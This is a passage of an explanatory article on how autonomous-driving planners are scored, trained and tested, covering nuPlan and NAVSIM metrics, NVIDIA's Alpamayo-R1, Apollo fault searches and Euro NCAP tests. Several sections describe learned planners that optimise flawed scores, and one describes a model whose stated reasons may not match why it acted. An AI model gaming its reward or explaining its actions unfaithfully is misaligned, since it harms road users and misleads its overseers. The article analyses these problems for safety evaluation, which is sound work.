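| It brakes hard for the pedestrian | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

The multiplier depends on the class of the thing hit, not on the speed of the impact. A collision that kills a pedestrian therefore gets the same multiplier as one that dents a bumper. The last two rows show a familiar weakness of weighted sums. With these figures, a near miss and an emergency stop get the same score, and a little more progress would give the near miss a better one.

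### Who is at fault in the scoring

The benchmarks assign fault largely by where the road users are at the moment of contact. In nuPlan, the car is at fault if it hits something in front of it, something stationary, or a road user in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle runs into the back of it or hits it while it is stopped. This keeps planners from losing points for other people's mistakes, but a planner that makes an unnecessary emergency stop also loses no extra points if a lorry then hits the car from behind.

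NAVSIM treats side impacts similarly. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on another learned planner, a side collision counts only if the car is in more than one lane or off the drivable area. So if a child runs into the side of a car that is keeping to its lane, the collision does not count against the planner, however fast the car was passing the school.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a newer version of NAVSIM's score that adds multipliers for red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The new version also cancels any penalty that the human driver in the recording would have received. This is sensible if the driver had to go round a broken-down lorry, but it also removes the penalty when the planner has the same bad habits as the driver.

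Neither version lists a multiplier for passing a stopped school bus. The original benchmark may have removed examples of drivers correctly waiting for one. To filter out labelling errors, NAVSIM dropped every scene in which the human's trajectory scored below 0.8. A driver who waits for an oncoming school bus makes no progress, so if the rule-based planner used for comparison would have driven on, the human scores 7/12, or 0.58, and NAVSIM would have removed the scene.

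### When the score becomes the training target

These scores matter more because researchers also use them to train planners, not only to compare finished ones. *iPad* uses them during training, so the network learns to produce trajectories that score highly. The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 competition took a similar approach. It trained an extended version of TransFuser to predict each part of the score for many candidate trajectories, then combined those predictions with a measure of how humanlike each candidate looked. It scored 91.3, against about 84 for TransFuser.

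That is a large gain, but it was measured on the same score that the winner had learned to predict, and the leaderboard reports only one training run. However reliable the gain is, the category-based penalties are now part of the network, even though nobody can find a class list in its weights. It learned them from a score that treats a cone as half as serious as a person.

It also learned from any labelling errors. Before later steps cleaned up the results, the detection software behind nuPlan's labels scored 86 out of 100 for short vehicles and 75 for pedestrians on a measure that counts both missed and false detections. If the labels miss a pedestrian, a trajectory through her is not penalised for hitting her. If she is labelled as a generic object, hitting her halves the multiplier instead of reducing it to zero. nuPlan has no class for animals, so a cat could be labelled only as a generic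 object, if at all.

NVIDIA avoids some of these problems with a penalty that ignores class. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a model that plans from camera images, adds up three terms to judge a trajectory's quality:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda_1 \lVert x - x_{\text{human}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_3 J$$

The middle indicator is 1 if the trajectory hits any surrounding obstacle and 0 otherwise. *J* measures jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), and the λ values weight the terms. A woman with a bicycle gets the same protection here whatever label the software gives her. The drawback is that when the planner can't avoid both a cone and a person, the formula doesn't favour hitting the cone.

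The penalty also ignores impact speed, so training can end up favouring a faster impact. The model proposes several trajectories for one scene, and training favours those with a better reward than the group's average. In an invented example, a child runs out so late that both proposed trajectories hit her. The penalty is 10 for a collision, plus 3 for the jerk of hard braking or 1 for that of gentle braking. The totals are 13 and 11, and the average is 12. The collision penalty is the same for both and cancels out, so training favours gentle braking, which hits her faster. The first term could correct this if the human in the recording braked hard, but recordings of such moments are rare. A network could therefore learn Uber's policy of not braking hard just to soften an impact, without anyone deciding on it.

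### Checking the trajectory before the car follows it

A separate check can stop a dangerous trajectory even if no one knows why the network proposed it. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo justified this approach to Axios by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

The check can be quite simple. One type of filter, called a control barrier function, limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin:

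$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here *h* is the margin, *ḣ* is its rate of change and α sets how strict the filter is. With α at 0.5 per second, the car may approach a stationary obstacle at up to 10 m/s when the margin is 20 metres, and at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres. If the network plans to go faster, the filter slows the car.

*PC-Diffuser* (2026) adds such a filter to a learned planner that had collided in 68 scenarios of a standard nuPlan test set, about 7% of the total. The researchers tested the filter separately on those 68 scenarios, where the unfiltered planner's collision rate is 100% by construction. No change to the planner can raise that rate, and the test cannot reveal collisions that the filter causes in other scenarios. The full test set, which the researchers also used, is therefore a fairer measure of whether a filter helps.

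Waymo's checking layer is more complicated. Waymo says the layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The company calls it independent, but according to its 2025 description, the main model supplies the objects the layer needs for validation, as well as signals for checking trajectories. If the main model fails to recognise a stopped school bus, the layer may approve an illegal pass because it has the same wrong information. Waymo does not say how often the layer intervenes, or what the car does if every proposed trajectory fails the check.

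NVIDIA separates the two parts further in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a learned end-to-end system handles the main driving task and a conventional safety system runs in parallel. According to the company's product page, the safety system has its own safety-certified perception and planning. Two systems with separate perception are less likely to miss the same pedestrian, but they need a firm rule about which one controls the brakes. In Tempe, the lack of such a rule was one reason Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

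### Planners that state their reasons

Before it produces a trajectory, Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation, for example that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments with explanations, some written by human annotators and the rest by other AI models. The instructions were to give the type of each important object (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user), along with its position and movement. The explanations therefore include classes, although the collision penalty does not depend on them.

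NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. Close encounters with other road users occurred in 3.0% of them, with a margin of error of 2.0 points. This rate was 25% lower than for a version that produced trajectories without explanations, which implies a rate of about 4% for that version. In 75 scenarios, the difference between 3% and 4% is less than one scenario, so it is very weak evidence of greater safety. The car also left the road 35% less often, which is more encouraging. Both results compare planning with and without explanations, so they do not measure the effect of the collision penalty.

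An explanation is useful to an investigator only if it matches both what the car did and why. NVIDIA addresses the first condition with a reward for consistency. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives the model 1 point if they match the action in the text and 0 if they don't. Reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37%, on NVIDIA's own measure. When the company rewarded only good explanations, consistency fell, so a model can learn to explain driving better while following its explanations less.

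An explanation can match the car's action without giving its cause. Suppose the car slows because the brake lights ahead come on, but the model generates the explanation that it is slowing for a pedestrian who is also present. The text matches the motion, and a second reward, which compares the explanation with the one in the training data, may also be high. The part of the model that produces the trajectory receives the camera images as well as the text, so it does not have to rely on the stated reason. A better test would be to remove the pedestrian from the simulation and see whether the car still slows.

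In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognising what is in a scene and deciding what to do. They gave general-purpose vision-language models 6,650 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. For two models of different sizes, scores on recognising objects and scenes had little connection with scores on choosing the right action, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 (1 would be a perfect match). They also tested 60 pairs of nearly identical-looking scenes. Nearly every model got both scenes right less often than its accuracy on single scenes would predict, which suggests that it was partly responding to irrelevant features the two shared. The models were older and answered questions instead of driving, so the results may not apply to a system like Alpamayo-R1. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion*,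 the published Alpamayo models serve as "teachers" for smaller models instead of being put directly into cars. Developers would have to test those smaller models again.

### Cues that no class list contains

The best argument for learned planners is that they can use evidence nobody thought to write a rule for. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes beside it. An ordinary planner might drive past, but Waymo's vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to take another route. A network could likewise learn to slow down when parked cars, school bags and a crossing guard appear together, even if it detects no child. Waymo argues that the data should determine what matters, instead of "brittle human priors".

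But the network may also learn the wrong cue. Drivers slow down near schools when there are signs, queues and children around, and the recordings do not show which of these they were responding to. A network that has learned to respond to the queue will drive well on most school days but too fast on a day without one. By contrast, Bouchard and colleagues say they can immediately identify a logical error in their rule engine's decisions. The engine drove autonomously for 98% of a 110 km urban test but, unlike a network, it cannot respond to anything its rules leave out.

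More data helps with rare cases only if it contains them. *Alpamayo-R1* uses 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and its reinforcement learning concentrates on examples where the model's preferences conflict with the reward. Developers can create emergencies in simulation, but the simulated people have to behave realistically. In nuPlan, vehicles can react to the car, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements because Karnchanachari and colleagues found them too hard to model. A planner trained in that simulation cannot learn that slowing down may encourage someone to step into the road.

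## Testing whether the rules do what they were meant to do

Nobody can read a learned planner's rules from its weights, and even a written rule may produce surprising results when its inputs come from perception and prediction software. Testers therefore have to infer the rule from how the car drives. If the car stops for a pedestrian, it may have responded to the software classifying her as a pedestrian, to her movement or to a parked van nearby. Rerunning the scene with only one of these changed can show which it was.

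### The same movement under a different label

Testers can keep a road user's movement fixed and change the type of road user. In simulation, they can overwrite the category label, which tests only the prediction software and the planner. On a track, they can change a dummy's clothes or stand it on a scooter, which also tests perception.

The car can respond differently to different things and still pass. For example, there are good reasons to leave a cyclist more room than a cardboard box. But each difference must be justified by how badly the person could be hurt, how they are likely to move or what the law requires.

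In an invented example, a person steps off the kerb 4.5 metres from the car's path and crosses at 1.5 m/s. The car is 41.7 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, so both would reach the same point in three seconds. The car brakes at 5 m/s², so it has to react within 1.6 seconds to stop in time. Testers run each case with the software's own label, then again with the label replaced by "pedestrian" from the moment the software detects the person.

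| Person crossing | Software's own label | Reaction time | Result | Reaction time with label replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Pedestrian | 0.6 s | Stops 14 m short | 0.6 s |
| Pushing a bicycle | Switches between bicycle and other | 2.1 s | Hits at 30 km/h | 0.6 s |
| Riding a scooter slowly | Bicycle | 1.3 s | Stops 4 m short | 0.6 s |
| Walking in a bulky costume | Pedestrian, once detected | 2.0 s | Hits at 26 km/h | 2.0 s |

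With the bicycle, replacing the label solves the problem, so the fault lies in how the software uses labels. Another run with the label fixed at "bicycle" would help locate the fault. If the car then reacted quickly, the changes of label would be the cause, probably because each new label erases the tracking history. If it still reacted late, the software probably predicts that anything labelled a bicycle will follow the lane.

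The scooter case would pass a test that counted only collisions, even though the vehicle reacts 0.7 seconds later to a scooter rider than to a pedestrian. The rider has no more protection than a pedestrian, and nothing justifies the delay. Testers need to record reaction times and remaining distances to catch it.

Replacing the label makes no difference for the person in costume because the software detects them too late, so changing the planner's rules for pedestrians would not help. The perception software needs better training data, or a second check that reacts to any solid object.

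### The same label with different movement

The opposite test keeps the label "pedestrian" fixed and changes the person's behaviour. She might stand at the kerb, walk along the pavement, walk towards the road, or stop halfway across and then run. A good planner slows earlier when she walks towards the road than when she walks beside it, and adjusts soon after she changes direction.

If the car responds the same way however a pedestrian moves, the planner is using only the behaviour expected of pedestrians in general. If it responds only when she enters the road, the software probably doesn't react until she breaks a rule.

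Testers can also raise the pedestrian's speed in small steps. Suppose the car brakes smoothly when she walks at 6.0 km/h but doesn't brake at all at 6.2 km/h. That suggests a fixed threshold somewhere in the software. Because real measurements of her speed vary by more than 0.2 km/h, the car could respond either way to the same pedestrian walking at the same speed.

### Injecting perception faults

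Fault injection means deliberately giving the planner wrong information. Testers might remove a pedestrian from the data for half a second, change her label every few frames, or give her a new ID as if she were a different person. Ideally, the fault delays braking by no longer than the fault lasts. If a half-second gap delays braking by two seconds, the software is probably rebuilding her tracking history from nothing. If a changed label causes the same delay while her position remains available, the software has the same flaw as Uber's software in Tempe.

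Adding objects that don't exist to the planner's input tests whether it overreacts to false detections. A car that makes an emergency stop for something that appears in a single frame will be dangerous to drive behind.

The faults need to resemble real ones. Yan and colleagues use a perception error model, which leaves out the sensors and describes only their mistakes:

$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

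*W* is the real scene and ε is the error. A Markov chain models missed detections, so the chance that the software misses an object depends on whether it missed that object a moment earlier. Misses therefore tend to come in runs.

Deleting frames at random would make the test far too easy, because it would produce too few long runs of misses. Suppose the software updates ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in ten given frames in a row, a full second, would be one in 10 billion. If 90% of misses were instead followed by another miss, the overall miss rate could still be 10%, but a run of misses would begin about every ten seconds, and 39% of those runs would last at least a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second.

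Figures in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) imply that, in fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard goes unnoticed for 0.8 seconds on average before the car detects it or crashes. This gives testers some idea of a realistic duration for a perception fault. In the model, a car can also detect a hazard and still respond badly, so testers need runs without perception faults for comparison. Otherwise, they may blame perception for a planning error.

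Yan and colleagues applied their model to adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front, and derived conditions under which the average squared error stays within a limit. This is useful, but the average can stay small even when a single large error causes a crash. Their model covers missing and noisy measurements but not wrong category labels, which anyone testing category-based rules would need to add.

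### Setting two rules against each other

To test whether one rule takes priority over another, testers build a scene in which the two require different actions, then strengthen the reason to follow the less important one. For Waymo's school bus remedy, they could keep the bus's stop arm extended and make the software register that the car is blocking the bus, first for five seconds, then for a minute, then for ten minutes. The car should wait in all three tests.

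If the car leaves at once, the rules are in the wrong order. If it leaves after 20 seconds, the planner may be adding up penalties or may have a time limit. Making the car block a second priority vehicle would help distinguish these two explanations, because the penalties would build up faster while the time limit would stay the same.

Testers have to think of a conflict between rules before they can write a test for it, which is difficult when 50 rules make 1,225 possible pairs. Some conflicts also involve parts of the planner that nobody regards as rules, such as the software that keeps the ride comfortable.

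### A search for faults in Apollo's planner

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such faults in version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner sorts every situation into one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The researchers found 80 possible transitions between scenes in the code, including staying in the same scene, and tested 30 of them.

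Each simulated test added one other vehicle, and the tool varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre (cutting in, braking or keeping to its lane). The tool scored the results on measures such as the distance between the vehicles, then built new tests from the highest-scoring ones. In a nine-hour comparison, the full tool found ten distinct faults and random testing found four.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran 20,635 tests and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 causes. The resulting rate of 2.5% is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary driving, because the tool was searching for it. Of the 520 cases, 407 had causes that left the car stuck or made it fail its task, such as an emergency stop, without a collision.

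In 48 cases the car stopped at a stop sign and never set off again. Apollo makes a car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and the software that handles stop signs ignores the wall once the car may go. But sometimes the car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the stop line. The planner then treated the situation as ordinary lane following, which had no way to remove the wall. The rule was meant to make the car stop and check for traffic, but the car stayed still long after it had done so.

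Another fault was a conflict between comfort and safety. Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 6 m/s². But its path-optimising software prevented full braking, and the car hit the vehicle. This fault caused only two of the 520 cases, so a smaller search could easily have missed it.

Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 causes and saw no side effects in later tests. Many of the others would need changes to the path optimisation, which could cause failures in situations that Apollo handles well.

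The tests included no pedestrians or cyclists, so they could not show whether Apollo treats people differently by class. They also left parts of the planner untested, covering about 63% of the decision branches in the code that the researchers examined. At right turns with traffic lights, the car always skipped the stage in which it should creep forward, because its configured speed was above the limit for entering that stage.

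### Weighting errors by their consequences

Standard perception scores count every missed object equally, whether it is a parked car two lanes away or a stopped car directly ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose scoring a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required braking is

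$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\,t_r)}$$

where Δ*v* is how fast the car is closing on the object, *R* is the distance between them and *t*<sub>r</sub> is the car's reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 80 metres away needs to brake at only 1.5 m/s². At 25 metres it needs 5.5 m/s². The score for a missed object is the highest value reached while the software is missing it. Kaul and colleagues class anything below 2 m/s² as safe and anything from 4 m/s² as critical or worse.

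The disruption caused by detecting an object that doesn't exist can be measured by multiplying the average braking by how long the false detection lasts. One false object in the public nuScenes dataset lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) in total. The braking was moderate throughout, so measuring only the hardest braking would have understated the disruption.

In tests of three perception systems on nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed tracks were safe by the braking measure, depending on the system and on whether the object was a car or a truck. A missed track is one object that the software fails to detect for some period. The raw number of misses therefore greatly overstates how many would have mattered.

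The number of severe misses is much less certain. The three systems together had 2,946 misses rated critical or worse, but roughly 90% of those involving cars were off the test car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The method includes any object that could physically reach the car's path, ignoring lanes and road edges. A stricter check, which projects a single path for each vehicle, left 47 severe misses, though it can overlook collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues call their severe counts upper bounds and recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, not to certify a car.

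The results also show why one score isn't enough. The system that combined cameras with lidar produced 3,440 false car tracks, while the two lidar-only systems produced more than 36,000 each. But it also had the highest number of severe misses of cars, with 919 against 696 and 764. An engineer who looked only at false tracks would therefore choose the system with the highest number of severe misses in this test. This doesn't prove that adding cameras causes more severe misses, because all three systems used the same confidence cut-off, which affects each one differently.

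The study covered only cars and trucks, so the 70% to 84% figure is no reason to be less concerned about missed pedestrians. Braking demand also doesn't account for injury. A child and a lorry at the same distance get the same score, although a collision would probably hurt the child far more than the lorry driver. Adding a harm model would make the score reflect that difference.

### What official tests cover

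Official tests mostly examine emergency braking in human-driven cars, but they show which of these comparisons an independent laboratory can carry out. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, specifies an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, an adult cyclist, a motorcyclist and a car as standard targets in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The tests include an adult crossing from either side and a child running out from behind an obstruction.

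In 2026 Euro NCAP began to reward cars that also cope with small variations in test conditions. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that about 80% of the points for frontal collisions still come from the standard range of tests, 10% from harder versions, such as tests at higher speeds, and 10% from what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers.

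Some robustness layers slightly vary the test dummy's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform under these variations, and a laboratory checks a random selection of the predictions on the track. In one check in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the adult pedestrian dummy crosses at 8 km/h.

Other layers change the road user's type or appearance, such as a standing electric scooter, which counts as a variation on the cyclist. For these, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's own data from real roads and does not require a track test. It accepts some loss of performance as long as the function stays available. The independent checks are therefore strongest when movement varies within a category, and weakest when appearance varies but movement stays the same. Category-based rules are most likely to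 go wrong in the second case.

The standard dummies also leave out many people, including children on bicycles, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. A manufacturer could test for all of them, but the rating gives little direct evidence of whether it has.

In the United States, NHTSA requires new light vehicles to have collision warnings and automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead and for pedestrians, but no separate system for cyclists. Most manufacturers must comply by September 2029, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins. Tests can also contain mistakes, and in an amendment that took effect in January 2025, NHTSA corrected an error in its scenario for a pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction.

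European approval rules, which draw heavily on United Nations regulations, set minimum performance levels. Palao and colleagues say that regulation still largely does not cover robustness. A car can therefore meet its legal requirements without an official comparison of how it responds to different kinds of people making the same movement.

### Clothing, size and background

Before the 2026 tests began, Euro NCAP's researchers ran four vehicles through a standard scene in which an adult crosses from the far side, changing one detail at a time. They put the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, stopped its legs from moving, made it jog on the spot and added a second pedestrian. They also added speed bumps, traffic cones and parked cars.

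Changing the target's speed, direction or starting position generally affected performance more than changing what the sensors detected. But some vehicles that scored well in the standard scene responded much more weakly when there were a few traffic cones beside the road or a parked car on the near side, even though the pedestrian's class and movement were the same. Palao and colleagues describe this as early research, and four vehicles are too few to represent all those on sale.

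Detection gaps between groups of people are harder to measure, because good software rarely misses anyone in simple conditions. Suppose a system misses 5% of adults and 10% of children at a given distance. In 20 runs with each dummy, testers would expect to see one missed adult and two missed children, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 430 runs with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

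Few track programmes can run one scene that many times, so researchers also need recorded traffic in which people have labelled children and adults. They have to compare the two groups at similar distances and in similar lighting, because children may appear in the recordings mostly near schools and in daylight. Children are also smaller, so they fill fewer camera pixels and return fewer lidar points at the same distance. Their size may explain a gap in detection but doesn't make it acceptable, so the car then has to drive more slowly where children are likely, or use sensors that can detect them sooner.

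### How many clean encounters prove a fix

Tests can show that a fault exists, but a few successful runs can't show that it is rare. If a car fails with probability *p* each time it meets a stopped school bus, its chance of handling *n* buses correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

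$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

Showing that a fix has helped takes less evidence than showing that the car is safe. If the old software passed one stopped school bus in 500 and the new software passes none in 1,500, that is enough to conclude that the new software does better. But 1 in 500 is a very poor record, so beating it proves little about whether the car is safe around school buses.

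The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and represent the conditions in which the car will operate. Meeting the same bus at the same stop 30,000 times would provide little evidence of how the car handles a bus parked round a bend. A software update can also change the failure rate, as Waymo's update of August 2025 did, so evidence from an older version may no longer apply.

The most serious difficulty is counting the encounters with buses. If the car's own software keeps the count, it will leave out every bus it failed to recognise, and the car is most likely to break the rule in those encounters. The car's log could therefore show thirty thousand clean encounters even if the car had passed buses illegally dozens of times. Cameras on the buses would provide an independent count.

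The same arithmetic makes it impractical to prove a whole car safe by driving it before launch. Popov and colleagues say a car must have no more than 10<sup>−5</sup> accidents an hour to match an average driver in Germany. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one car. They argue that developers need other grounds for confidence before putting large numbers of cars on the road.

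Near misses are more common than crashes, so a change in their number shows up much earlier. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, recommends recording near-collisions and broken traffic rules as well as crashes. It cites a US study of 100 cars with human drivers that recorded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents over about two million miles. But Reed warns that minor and serious accidents may have very different causes. A planner that brakes more gently could have fewer recorded near misses and still hit more people.

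### What a fleet's crash rate can show

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are enough to support some conclusions about serious injuries. Reed gives a British rate for 2019 of 77 people killed or seriously injured per billion miles. This is only a rough comparison, because American cities differ from British roads, but at that rate 200 million miles would produce about 15 such casualties. A fleet with the same underlying rate would have a less than 1 in 5,000 chance of having three or fewer.

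Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. In the British figures, roughly 6% of those casualties died, or about one death per 220 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet that drove 200 million miles without killing anybody could still have a true rate as high as one death per 67 million miles, about three times the British figure.

In Waymo's published comparisons, its cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers in the places where it operates. This is good evidence about the driving as a whole. The cars don't get drunk or look at their phones, and any faults in their rules have not been frequent or harmful enough to cancel those advantages. The comparison still depends on finding human driving that is similar in location, road type and crash reporting.

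A low crash rate can also hide a bad rule. Waymo's first school bus defect, which let cars pass stopped buses, added nothing to the crash rate because it led to no reported collisions. If one of those passes had seriously injured a child, the rate would have risen by one casualty in many millions of miles and could still have looked excellent. Koopman and Widen address this problem by demanding both fewer deaths and careful driving. To find out whether the school bus rule works, somebody has to count how many stopped buses the cars meet and how many they pass.
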